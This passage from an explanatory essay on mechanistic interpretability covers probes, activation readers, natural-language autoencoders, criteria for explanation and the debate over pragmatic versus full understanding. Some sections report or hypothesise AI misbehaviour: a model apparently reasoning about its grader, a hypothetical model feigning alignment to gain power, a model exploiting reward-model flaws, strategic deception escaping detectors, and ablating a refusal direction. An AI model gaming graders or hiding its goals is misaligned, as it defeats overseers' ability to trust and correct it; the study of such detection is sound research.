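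Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction is not Explanation*, found a more embarrassing case. They studied a common way to find out what a language model has learned about words: predicting people's judgements from the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at its input. In one set of judgements, people rated 534 concepts on 62 scales, such as how bright or tasty they are. From BERT's embeddings, the researchers predicted how the scales ranked for each concept with a correlation of 0.74.

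They then replaced every rating with the difference in length between the two words. "Sun" has three letters and "bright" has six, so the sun's brightness became 3. The correlation for these ratings was 0.71 or 0.73 (the paper gives both figures), not significantly different from the result with the original ratings. The researchers think this probably happened because word lengths produced so many ties between scales. Whatever the reason, a correlation of about 0.7 is not evidence that BERT encodes the sun's brightness.

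The other tests used lists of features, such as "is a bird", for 541 nouns. The score combines the share of the method's ten likeliest features that are correct with the share of the correct features that appear among those ten. BERT's embeddings scored 0.25, while predicting the lists from the lists themselves scored only 0.27. When the researchers gave each noun random categories, so that a raven might be a fruit and a building, the score fell only to 0.23. This small drop is less surprising than they suggest, because most of what the method had to predict was still true. A noun had about 13 features on average, and three of a raven's features were categories.

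Embeddings may still contain knowledge of meaning despite these results. When the researchers instead checked whether the method put each concept near the right neighbours, the real ratings scored 0.56 and the word lengths only 0.30. They concluded that the method recovers which concepts resemble each other, but not the properties that make them alike. The datasets were small, and the embeddings came from BERT's input, before it had processed any context. A better measure or a good control would have exposed the nonsense, so the experiments mainly support using one.

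### From present to used, and further

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that information is present. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased information from BERT's activations to test whether the model used it. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it relied on, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until no probe could do better than always guessing the most common label. Then they passed the altered activations to BERT's final layer and counted how often it still produced the right word.

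A probe could identify fine-grained parts of speech from BERT's representations with 89.5 per cent accuracy, and erasing the part-of-speech information cut BERT's word accuracy from 94.1 to 12.3 per cent. Some of that drop was general damage from removing 585 of the 768 directions, since removing 585 random directions cut accuracy to 56.5 per cent. The 44-point difference between the two results is evidence that parts of speech mattered in particular.

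Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.1 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for guessing. After the researchers erased this information, BERT's accuracy went from 94.0 to 94.2 per cent. Like h₂ in the toy network, the information was easy to read but made no difference to the output. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much erasing the property affected BERT's accuracy.

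This result concerns only what happens after the erasure. The researchers suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer use them by the end. In that experiment, BERT's input also included the word it had to produce. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases begin lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.9, while erasing random directions lowered it to 57.5.

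A network can't use information it doesn't have, but a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is missing. The probe may have been trained to detect the wrong thing, or to detect it in the wrong form. With a network trained on games of Othello, researchers at first couldn't train linear probes to tell whether a square held a black or a white piece. The probes worked once researchers trained them to tell whether the piece belonged to the player whose turn it was.

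Showing that a network uses some information falls far short of explaining the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish several claims that researchers tend to conflate, each of which needs its own evidence: that information is present, that the network uses it, that a part has a particular role, and that the parts and their roles fit together in a particular way.

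In the toy network, a probe shows that h₂ carries information, and flipping h₁ shows that the network uses h₁. But we still don't know what h₁ represents. It might record that the text is polite, or it might be the result of an earlier layer weighing politeness against several other factors. Flipping h₁ would flip the output in either case. To tell the two apart, a researcher could vary the politeness of the text while keeping the other factors fixed, then vary those factors while keeping politeness fixed, and see when h₁ changes. She would still need to find out how the earlier parts of the network work together to produce h₁.

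Hu and colleagues cite songbird research as a warning against inferring what a part does from the effect of silencing it. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the region permanently, the singing recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits further along, so its effect is a poor guide to what the region itself does. Ablation in neural networks has a similar problem, because later parts of the network can partly compensate for the ablated one, by an amount that varies with the input.

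Their example of how parts fit together is a mouse preparing to move. Neurons on both sides of its brain keep up a pattern of activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its pattern came back, but when they silenced both, the pattern didn't return. Both experiments were needed to show that each side can keep the pattern going and restore it in the other.

Hu and colleagues add that any result depends on how researchers measured it. They also want researchers to treat the choice of unit, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis, and to revisit it after checking which findings hold across different networks and conditions. They don't expect a single study to do all of this. By their standards, a probe alone begins to support the first claim, while fine-tuning alone supports none of the claims because it replaces the network they are about.

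### Activation readers

The objection is easier to forget with activation readers, because they produce sentences that look just like explanations.

One kind, the activation oracle, answers questions about activations. To use it, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, run the model they are studying on some text and record its activations. They then give the reader a prompt that contains placeholder symbols and a question, such as whether the text is positive. At each placeholder, in an early layer, they change the reader's own activations h to

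h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖,

where v is a recorded activation and the double bars mean its overall size. The formula adds v after rescaling it to the same size as h. The reader then continues as usual and writes an answer.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their readers on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about instructions the studied model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and questions asking for the words just before or after the recorded ones. This training rewards a reader for correct answers, but it doesn't show how the reader gets from v to an answer. The researchers say they give up mechanistic understanding in exchange for "black-box interpretability". They also warn that the readers often guess wrong and will usually answer anyway, because nobody trained them to express doubt.

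The other kind, the natural-language autoencoder, needs no known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe Anthropic's version, which has two parts. A verbaliser turns an activation h into a text z, and a reconstructor turns the text back into an activation R(z). Both start out as copies of the studied model, and the researchers first fine-tune them on summaries of texts that another Claude model wrote. Then they train the two together to reduce the average of

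‖h − R(z)‖²,

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns to rebuild activations more closely, and the verbaliser gets a higher reward for texts that make this possible. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60–80 per cent of the variation in the originals. Nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the researchers can't reward the verbaliser for telling the truth, and successful rebuilding has to stand in for it.

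Accurate reconstruction is an imperfect substitute for a correct explanation. In the toy network, a verbaliser could write "this text is about dogs" for one of the four hidden states, and use cats, horses and fish for the others. A reconstructor that had learned the code would rebuild every state perfectly, even if none of the network's inputs mentioned an animal. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the general point that a text can contain enough to identify an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar reader, built by Chalnev, whose texts identified the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time. Chalnev took this mostly as proof that the round trip from activation to text and back worked, not that the descriptions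 were good. Plain linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

Anthropic's autoencoders don't seem to use a code as arbitrary as the one with the animals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the texts, or translating them into French, made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so most of the information must be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The verbalisers still produced false statements about the input text at a substantial rate, and further training didn't reduce that rate. For example, the output for a passage about Korean history included the name of a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

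The paper calls the verbaliser "fundamentally a black box, non-mechanistic method". Nobody can tell which part of an activation led to a given sentence. The verbaliser is also an entire language model, so its output could include its own inferences that appear to be information from the activation. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this. Even a perfectly accurate verbaliser would describe only what an activation contains at one point in the calculation, not the algorithm that the network is running.

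Companies use the method anyway. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that audits of new models commonly include it. During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, the method helped researchers find cases where the model appeared to be reasoning about how a grader would mark it, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading.

### Four criteria for a mechanistic explanation

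Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, say what would count as more than this. By their definition, an explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to be:

- model-level, meaning that it concerns the neural network itself and not the larger system of prompts, tools and software around it;
- ontic, meaning that it refers to things that are really there and not to convenient fictions;
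- causal-mechanistic, meaning that it goes step by step from cause to effect without unexplained gaps;
- falsifiable, which in the usual sense means that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

They add that the explanation's intermediate steps should match the network's own. Getting the same outputs is not enough.

The criteria apply to claims, so to use them on a tool one first has to ask what it claims.

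| | Probe | Fine-tuned model | Activation reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | "This layer carries information about French" | None about the mechanism | "The model thinks the user is French" |
| Model-level | Yes | Nothing to assess | Yes |
| Ontic | Partly | Nothing to assess | Unclear |
| Causal-mechanistic | No | Nothing to assess | No |
| Falsifiable | Yes | Nothing to assess | Sometimes |

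The probe does fairly well, because it makes a claim about real activations that new examples or a control task could refute. It is less certain that the direction it found is a unit in the network's own calculation and not just a direction that happens to fit the data. The probe clearly fails the causal-mechanistic criterion, because it includes no effect and no steps leading to one.

Fine-tuning changes a network without making any claim about it. The developer can make a causal claim, such as "training on these examples made the model more polite", which is testable and may be true. But that claim links the training data to the behaviour without describing anything in between.

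The activation reader's sentences are the hardest to judge. "The text is in French" is easy to check against the text, but "The model thinks the user is French" is harder to check because nobody can observe what the model thinks, and "thinks" may not correspond to anything definite in the activations. Researchers can still test such a sentence indirectly, by changing the input or the activations in ways that should have an effect if the sentence is true.

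These criteria are demanding. "The output depends on h₁" would also fail, since it leaves out how the network computes h₁, and few published results about large models leave no gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend the criteria to distinguish one kind of research from others, and they state that research that doesn't meet them can still be useful.

### How far the objection goes

Taken literally, the objection is too broad. Sparse autoencoders also come from optimisation, and an explanation that a computer found by searching through millions of candidates could still be true. The objection does support a narrower conclusion, that a good score is evidence only for claims the score depends on. A probe's accuracy depends on whether the activations contain the information, not on what the network then does with it. Claims about how the network uses the information need other evidence, though a probe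 may be a good way to start looking for it.

Suppose a researcher has a probe that decodes politeness from h₁, and flipping h₁ reverses the network's output. She can now say that the network gave the output +1 because the text was polite, and that it would have given −1 if the text had been rude. On Woodward's interventionist account this is an explanation, although a partial one, since she can't yet say how the network detects politeness.

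She should also check that h₁ stands for politeness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow a test for this from the philosopher Harding. A representation must carry the information, affect the network's behaviour, and be able to misrepresent. If the researcher copies h₁ from a run on a polite text into a run on a rude one, the network should treat the rude text as polite.

In real language models, only some of what a probe relies on affects the model's behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke activations down into features with a sparse autoencoder and changed groups of these features, with random groups for comparison. Changing some of them altered the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour, and the results suggest that many of the features a probe gives weight to are like this. A smaller set affected both. So the objection holds for much of what these probes were reading, but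 there is a good case for including the features that affected both in an explanation.

Researchers can also dismiss a probe too quickly when an intervention has no effect. Removing one direction often leaves the information readable elsewhere in the activations. Elazar and colleagues had to remove 36 directions over 18 rounds to erase information about where phrases begin. If they had stopped after the first round and seen no effect, they would have learned little about whether BERT used that information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) likewise warns that ablating a single direction is not a test of necessity.

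Hardly anyone thinks that a probe alone explains much. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which sets out Google DeepMind's practical approach, lists probing with prompting and steering among the simple methods to try first on a task. This reason for using probes doesn't depend on their explaining anything. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argues in *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* that solving a problem nobody else can solve is evidence that an insight is real. His argument presupposes that there is an insight to validate. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks also says that standard machine learning is better than interpretability for problems that people can easily detect from a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning away a visible fault would be standard machine learning, so on this view its success would not count in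 favour of interpretability.

Some advocates resist a sharp line between analysing models and improving them. Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, says that the best interpretability techniques tend to be those that can directly improve models. That may well be true, but it is compatible with the objection, because good explanations could usually be useful even if many useful methods explain nothing.

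A tool that explains nothing by itself can also lead someone to an explanation. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied their autoencoder, the texts it produced kept mentioning Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected that the training data contained questions translated into English next to answers left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The autoencoder gave them a good hint about where to look, but the explanation was the faulty data.

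The objection also matters to people who only want results. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* argues that developers who build a deception probe without a mechanistic understanding only postpone the work, because they need that understanding later to validate the probe. The toy network shows how this could happen. While h₁ and h₂ agree on 95 per cent of inputs, the French detector predicts the network's behaviour very well. If the mix of inputs changes and they agree only half the time, the detector predicts no better than chance, although it still reads h₂ perfectly. Someone who knew about the zero would have expected this drop, which could not be predicted from the probe's original score.

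## The case that understanding must be shown in prediction or control

Neither a good score nor a plausible but unchecked explanation shows that anyone understands a network. People who think understanding must be shown in prediction or control usually argue that explanations of networks are easy to produce, that many of them fit the same observations, and that a sense of insight doesn't show which one is true. They conclude that a researcher has reason to believe an explanation only if it has led to a prediction that could easily have failed, or to an intervention that worked as expected.

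### Many explanations of one behaviour

Evidence for a plausible explanation is easy to find even when the explanation is wrong. Chris Olah, who helped to found mechanistic interpretability, gives an example in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). Image models reliably develop a detector for dogs' heads. The layer before it has separate detectors for snouts, fur and eyes, and a probe can combine these into an accurate dog-head detector, even though the network doesn't combine them until the next layer. A researcher who expected a dog-head detector in the earlier layer would therefore seem to find one. Networks compute so many things that some will correlate with almost any sensible guess.

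Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the rival explanations of a network small enough to search thoroughly. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed the exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if exactly one of the bits is 1. They found 85 circuits that gave all the right answers without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they found on average about 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the activations. That makes more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with each other.

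The problem got worse as the networks grew. When the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of such explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity. Language models have to compute many things with their neurons, so these figures may have little relevance to them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, a 2026 paper, studied language models directly, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and found that their circuits were not unique either. But the different circuits implemented identical functions, which is a milder problem than having thousands of incompatible algorithms.

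In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would report the same thing about a model. The answer matters because European law requires companies to document the logic of high-risk AI systems. Mahale studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences like "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a book to" with the right name. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as how to ablate a part of the model and how to score a circuit, using only options from published software. Of the resulting combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour arises and how many parts are involved.

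Two analyses picked at random gave different statements 73 per cent of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in the early layers and the next most common placed it in the late ones. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their connections.

The 73 per cent somewhat exaggerates the disagreement, because the statements mention size and the circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale dropped size from the statements and compared only circuits of the same size, the analyses disagreed 27 per cent of the time. Random circuits disagreed 38 per cent of the time, so the analyses were detecting something real. Some of the 7,561 analyses may also be better than others, even if all are defensible, and the study covers only one model and one task. Still, a company that has to file one of these statements would want analysts to agree more often than these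 analyses did.

### Why insight is a poor guide

When several explanations are available, people tend to believe the one that makes things seem clear. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts two studies that suggest this is unwise. Rozenblit and Keil found that people think they know how zips and bicycles work until someone asks them for a detailed explanation. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues found that people who had seen explanations of an AI model's behaviour felt they understood the model but were bad at predicting its decisions in new cases.

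Leavitt and Morcos (2020) say in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that researchers have the same weakness. They think interpretability relies too much on pictures, which can give a strong feeling of understanding whether or not they represent the network faithfully. Their main example is saliency maps, heat maps that are supposed to show which parts of an image affected a network's output. Another example is a neuron that responds to images of static. A common way to find out what a neuron detects is to generate the image that activates it most, but for this neuron the method might generate a plain grey square.

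Intuitions about small systems can also fail in large ones. A number drawn from a standard bell curve will probably be close to zero, but a list of 1,000 such numbers, treated as a point in 1,000-dimensional space, will almost always be between 29 and 34 units from the centre. Nearly all such lists therefore lie in a thin shell around the centre. Activations are lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers, so a researcher who pictures them as points on a page may be badly wrong about them. Leavitt and Morcos want researchers to keep using intuition to form hypotheses, and then to test those hypotheses.

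### What makes a prediction risky

Probability theory gives a simple rule for how strongly a successful prediction supports an explanation:

odds after success = odds before × P(success if the explanation is true) ÷ P(success if it is false).

Suppose a researcher thinks an explanation has a 50 per cent chance of being true, and that its prediction is certain to succeed if it is true. If the prediction would also succeed 95 per cent of the time when the explanation is false, success raises her confidence only to 51 per cent, whereas if it would succeed only 5 per cent of the time, success raises her confidence to 95 per cent.

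For the network that identifies fish by the fishermen's fingers, predicting that it will get the next trophy photograph right is almost worthless as a test, since everyone expects that anyway. The prediction that it will do badly on a fish lying by itself on ice is risky, because someone who thought the network relied on fins would expect the opposite.

Control counts as evidence in the same way. An engineer who tries a thousand steering directions and keeps the best one will probably get some result whatever she believes about the network. If she uses an explanation to choose a single direction and it works the first time, the success is much harder to attribute to luck.

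### Marks's two fears

Marks, the Anthropic researcher who wants researchers to prove the value of interpretability on practical problems, worries that an insight may be illusory, as with many saliency maps, or true but unimportant. As an example of the second, he imagines a researcher discovering that a rare numerical problem makes GPT-2's internal representation of the phrase "tough luck" 1.00001 times as large as it should be. This might interest a few people, but it is hard to see what anyone could do with it.

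Insights can also be unimportant because the goal is still far away. Marks's example is the hope that neuroscience would lead to a truth serum. Neuroscientists have presumably learned things that bring such a serum closer, but as far as he knows, no serum based on their work is more effective than alcohol. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the field is a few discoveries away from an effective serum or nowhere near one.

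His remedy for both fears is to demonstrate downstream applications, meaning tasks whose goals can be stated without mentioning interpretability. "Make this model more honest" qualifies, but "Find the circuit for this behaviour" doesn't, because by definition only interpretability can do it. An illusory insight should fail when someone tries to use it, and an insight that solves such a task is less likely to be trivial.

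Marks adds that the method must beat baselines that don't use interpretability in a fair fight, where every method gets the same resources. If a researcher makes a model more honest using its internals and some examples of honest answers, she should compare her method with telling the model to be honest, putting the examples in the prompt, and fine-tuning on them. She has to beat the best existing baseline, even if she has never heard of it. But the baselines can't use newly collected data that would make the problem easy. Marks also accepts toy problems, since he thinks a fair fight on one provides most of the validation.

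The comparison with baselines gives evidence about whether the insight is true, as well as whether it is useful, because it helps estimate the last term in the formula above, the chance of success if the explanation is false. If a method that doesn't use the insight does equally well, then success was likely anyway and is weak evidence for the insight.

This happened to Marks's own work when another researcher matched his method for removing gender bias from a classifier simply by deleting gendered words from the data. Marks concluded that his method had worked as intended, because its ablations had removed enough information to change what the classifier learned. But it hadn't beaten the best baseline, and he could no longer rule out that it was just an elaborate way of deleting words. He thinks it might still work where deleting words fails, but that only an experiment can settle this.

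It matters a lot which methods count as baselines. In *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, Marks defines interpretability as techniques that rely on a human understanding of a model's internal computation. A probe used only as a classifier is therefore a baseline, even though it takes activations as input. If it outperforms interpretability methods, that counts against the need for interpretability.

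When an explanatory method is fairly compared with a baseline, a loss is less informative than a win. Some researchers tested sparse autoencoders by building classifiers from a few of the autoencoders' features and checking whether these worked better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data. Marks argues that the ordinary probes might have done just as well even if the autoencoders had broken the activations down perfectly, because a classifier that uses fewer concepts won't necessarily generalise better. An explanation can be entirely true and still give no advantage on the chosen task.

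### Testing a prediction without a practical task

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from a Google DeepMind team, asks for less when a project aims at understanding. Researchers can test a falsifiable prediction derived from their hypothesis. For example, if a chatbot's refusals of harmful requests depend on a single direction in its activations, ablating that direction should make it comply. Hardly anyone wants that result, but the test need not be useful or outperform other methods. The paper does want the phenomenon to be connected to a larger goal, which for this team is making advanced AI go well.

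This is a weaker requirement than Marks's, though the two mostly suit different claims. A researcher who says her new method is the right tool for a job should compare it with other tools, and the DeepMind team agrees. But a comparison with prompting would not tell her much about whether a claim about the model itself is true, such as the claim that refusal depends on one direction.

She still needs a prediction that would probably fail if her claim were false. If ablating any direction of similar size also made the chatbot comply, her result would not be evidence that this direction was special. Random directions are therefore the right comparison for her claim, much as prompting and fine-tuning are the right comparisons for a claim about a method.

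### Three versions of the demand

People who insist on prediction or control may mean that someone with an untested explanation doesn't understand the network at all, that she has no good reason to believe her explanation, or that other work deserves the funding more.

The claim that understanding must be shown in prediction or control resembles verificationism, which the logical positivists defended in the 1920s and 1930s. They held that a statement that is not true or false by definition has factual meaning only if some possible observation could count for or against it. On this view, two explanations of a network do not really differ if no possible test could distinguish them.

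Verificationism has several well-known problems. It appears to fail its own test, because it doesn't seem to be true by definition and it is hard to think of an observation that would support it. A version that requires conclusive proof would exclude scientific laws, because nobody can observe every case they cover. Philosophers tried to require only some support from observation, but their definitions still allowed nearly any sentence. And a hypothesis rarely implies an observation by itself. If silencing a neuron doesn't change the next word, the explanation of that neuron might be wrong, or later layers might have compensated.

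A simpler objection is that a researcher can understand a network before she tests her explanation of it. Suppose she works out the correct explanation on Monday and tests it on Friday. The experiment gives her the first good reason to think she understands the network, but it doesn't change the network or her ability to reason about it. If understanding is a skill, as de Regt thinks, she already had it on Monday, just as a swimmer can swim even when she is out of the water.

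Few researchers seem to hold this version. The closest thing to it is Karl Popper's line, quoted at the start of Leavitt and Morcos's paper, that an unfalsifiable statement "does not speak about reality". But Popper proposed falsifiability to distinguish science from non-science, and he didn't think unfalsifiable statements were meaningless. Leavitt and Morcos themselves only argue for better tests. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's falsifiability criterion requires only that a test is possible, so an untested explanation can meet it.

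The claim about belief is much more popular. Leavitt and Morcos make a version of it, and it is one reason Nanda wants objective tasks. Marks's fear of illusory insights also supports it, though he says only that success on a downstream task is evidence, not that it is the only evidence.

This claim would go too far if made absolute, because an explanation's fit with known facts is also some evidence for it, and researchers can sometimes replace an experiment with a proof. Olah and colleagues (2020) point out in *Zoom In* that claims about a small enough circuit become questions of mathematical reasoning. In the earlier toy network, for example, the zero in the formula proves that h₂ never affects the output. But Olah and colleagues acknowledge that claims about circuits cover much less than the behaviour of a whole model.

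The claim about funding doesn't depend on whether explanations are true. The DeepMind team reduced its work on sparse autoencoders because the autoencoders didn't seem useful enough to justify the field's investment, though the team still considered them useful for discovering unexpected things. Barez, Haklay and colleagues would judge the whole field by the decisions it makes possible. Marks's fear of unimportant insights is another reason to accept such a claim. Nanda accepts the claims about both belief and funding but treats them as separate. He says an insight can pass an objective test and still be useless, so he looks for tests that also track something he cares about.

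The different versions of this argument are easy to confuse. The fact that an explanation has never helped anyone do anything is a fair point in an argument about funding, but it is a weak reason to think the explanation is false unless someone has tried and failed to use it in a way that should have worked.

### Two ways to compute parity

A small example shows why it matters what kind of prediction people ask for. The parity of three bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose that two networks compute it. The two-step network computes

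m = x₁ ⊕ x₂, and then y = m ⊕ x₃,

where ⊕ means exclusive-or and y is the output. The pattern network has four detectors, one for each of the odd patterns 100, 010, 001 and 111, and outputs 1 if any of them is active.

| Input | Output of both networks | Two-step network with m flipped | Pattern network with the 111 detector silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
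| 011 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The networks give the same output for each of the eight possible inputs, so a person who sees only inputs and outputs can predict either network perfectly without knowing which one she has. But if she can intervene on the parts, she can tell them apart. Flipping m reverses all eight outputs, while silencing one detector changes only one output.

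The networks also respond differently to the same intervention, so the difference is not only due to comparing flipping with silencing. If she silences m, so that it is always 0, four outputs change. If she flips the 111 detector, so that it is active for every pattern except 111, five outputs change, because 111 now gives 0 and the four even patterns give 1.

A researcher who thinks she has the two-step network can therefore make the risky prediction that flipping the part she has identified as m will reverse every answer. If she actually has the pattern network and has mistaken a detector for m, her prediction will fail.

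Marks describes a more worrying pair of models. One is aligned, meaning roughly that it has the goals its developers intended. The other behaves identically on every input testers can think of, but only to gain power later. He suggests looking for a difference inside them. Changing the second model's beliefs about whether it is being tested should change its behaviour, but the same change should have little effect on the aligned model. Unlike the parity networks, these models would behave differently on some inputs, but testers may be unable to produce any of them. Telling the models apart would also be a downstream application, since people want to know which model is safe whether or not they care about interpretability.

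Marks cites an experiment as a proof of concept. Researchers gave auditors a model with odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes and naming Python variables in an unusual style. The model had learned in training that the system scoring its answers favoured these habits. Using interpretability, the auditors could detect that the model was representing the idea of flaws in that system, and that this affected its behaviour. This gave a shared explanation for habits that could have been unrelated quirks. Marks notes that some methods that look only at behaviour could also uncover this, so the experiment shows that the approach can work but not that it is necessary.

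### Which predictions count

Most defenders of full understanding already accept that their explanations should pass tests that intervene on the network. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues called circuits "very much falsifiable" because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change if she edits its weights. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a post by a member of OpenAI's interpretability team, defends the goal of fully understanding networks and proposes similar tests. One test replaces a feature's real activations with the ones the explanation implies and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another is causal scrubbing, in which researchers swap in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies the swap shouldn't matter. According to the post, all existing methods score exactly zero on the strongest tests available, so researchers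 have to use weaker ones.

If predictions about interventions count, the two sides disagree more about which tests are good enough than about whether to test explanations. Researchers may also accept the principle but fail to apply it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) says that a falsifiable claim about a model's internal faults needs a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects, and clear criteria for success. It finds that many current mechanistic interpretations do not meet these requirements.

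An explanation that passes every intervention test so far may have rivals that pass them too. Méloux and colleagues took two different algorithms for exclusive-or and searched a small network for neurons that could be carrying out the steps of each. To test a match, they changed the neurons' activations and checked whether the output changed as it would in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and together they had 159 different matches in the network.

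In the parity example, one experiment was enough to choose between the two explanations because they implied different results. The exclusive-or algorithms each passed tests that the researchers had designed for that algorithm alone. Choosing between them would require an intervention for which they imply different results. Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, that an explanation must cover the whole state of the network and justify anything it leaves out. That would rule out some explanations that work only because they ignore most of the network.

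Rival explanations of a network may predict the same result for every possible intervention. Méloux and colleagues compare them to two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities but give identical predictions. Either explanation is enough for someone who only wants to predict and control the network. If she also wants to know what is really going on inside it, no further experiment on the network could help her choose between them.

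Marks has reason to want practical tasks as well as interventions, because a new kind of claim can appear before anyone has a good test for it. Researchers developed many of the standard ablations only after new kinds of claims had appeared. A practical task avoids this delay, since people can judge whether a model has become more honest without first inventing a test for the theory behind the method.

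However, practical tasks can mislead too. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark and miss every case of strategic deception. Some true differences also won't show up unless someone thinks of the right practical task. The parity networks are equally good at every task that depends only on their outputs. Their difference would matter to an engineer who expected parts to fail, because losing m spoils four answers out of eight and losing a detector spoils only one. But researchers could discover that difference by ablation long before any engineer needed to know it.

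## Full understanding or usefulness as the aim of research

Researchers who agree on how to test an explanation of a network can still disagree about whether looking for one is the best use of their time. This disagreement became public in December 2025. On 1 December, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, published a defence of that aim on 5 December. On 9 December, David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab, defended research that has no practical purpose in view.

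### Working back from a goal

The DeepMind team's priority is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to turn out well for humanity. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team now chooses projects to serve this goal. A researcher picks a "North Star", a smaller goal that would bring the larger one closer. The North Star usually concerns future models, so she can't work on it directly and also picks a proxy task that she can measure on today's models. She then asks whether success on the proxy task would convince her that she was closer to the North Star, and chooses a different task if it wouldn't.

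For example, training data sometimes contains a misleading cue that nobody can realistically remove, such as hints that the model is in training. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, two researchers whom the team supervised, wanted to control what a model learns from such data. For their proxy task, they trained a model on data in which every example contained a misleading cue, and tried to stop the model from learning the cue without changing the data. After several methods failed, they succeeded by ablating the directions in the activations that corresponded to the unwanted concept.

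The team tells researchers to try the quickest methods first and to develop new ones only when those fail. Its members admit they are biased towards fancy techniques, and they point out that any added complexity means more settings to adjust and more possible bugs.

A researcher can also start a project from curiosity rather than from a task, provided she sets a time limit in advance. The team aims for two weeks, though it says the right length depends on the project. When the time is up, she looks for a task that would show her insight is real. If she can't find one, she should usually move on. If she extends the project, she should do so only once, with a new time limit.

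One such exploration compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model stops to reconsider. The base model could also reconsider fairly well when given the "Wait", which suggested that it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. To test this, the researchers had the base model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to decide when to reconsider. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance. The researchers thought of this task only after they had the idea, and it tests a claim about what the model had learned from training.

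The team changed course partly because it was disappointed with sparse autoencoders, on which it had spent much of 2024. It had measured progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations at a given level of sparsity. The scores improved, but nobody could say what a smaller error implied about the autoencoders' usefulness. Other obstacles made complete reverse-engineering seem remote. Networks partly compensate for ablated parts, which makes causal experiments harder to interpret. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so one piece of behaviour can involve thousands of passes through the network. The team suspects that networks contain some readable structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have hardly begun to explain.

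It also came to think that partial understanding is often enough. For example, steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its rate of misbehaviour in Anthropic's tests from zero to roughly 8 per cent.

Timing matters to the argument because the team wants research to pay off within about ten years and takes seriously the possibility that AGI is only two to five years away. It calls reverse-engineering networks one bet among several and doesn't want everyone to abandon it. More controversially, it proposes judging that bet, like the others, by results on tasks.

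### When looking at the data is enough

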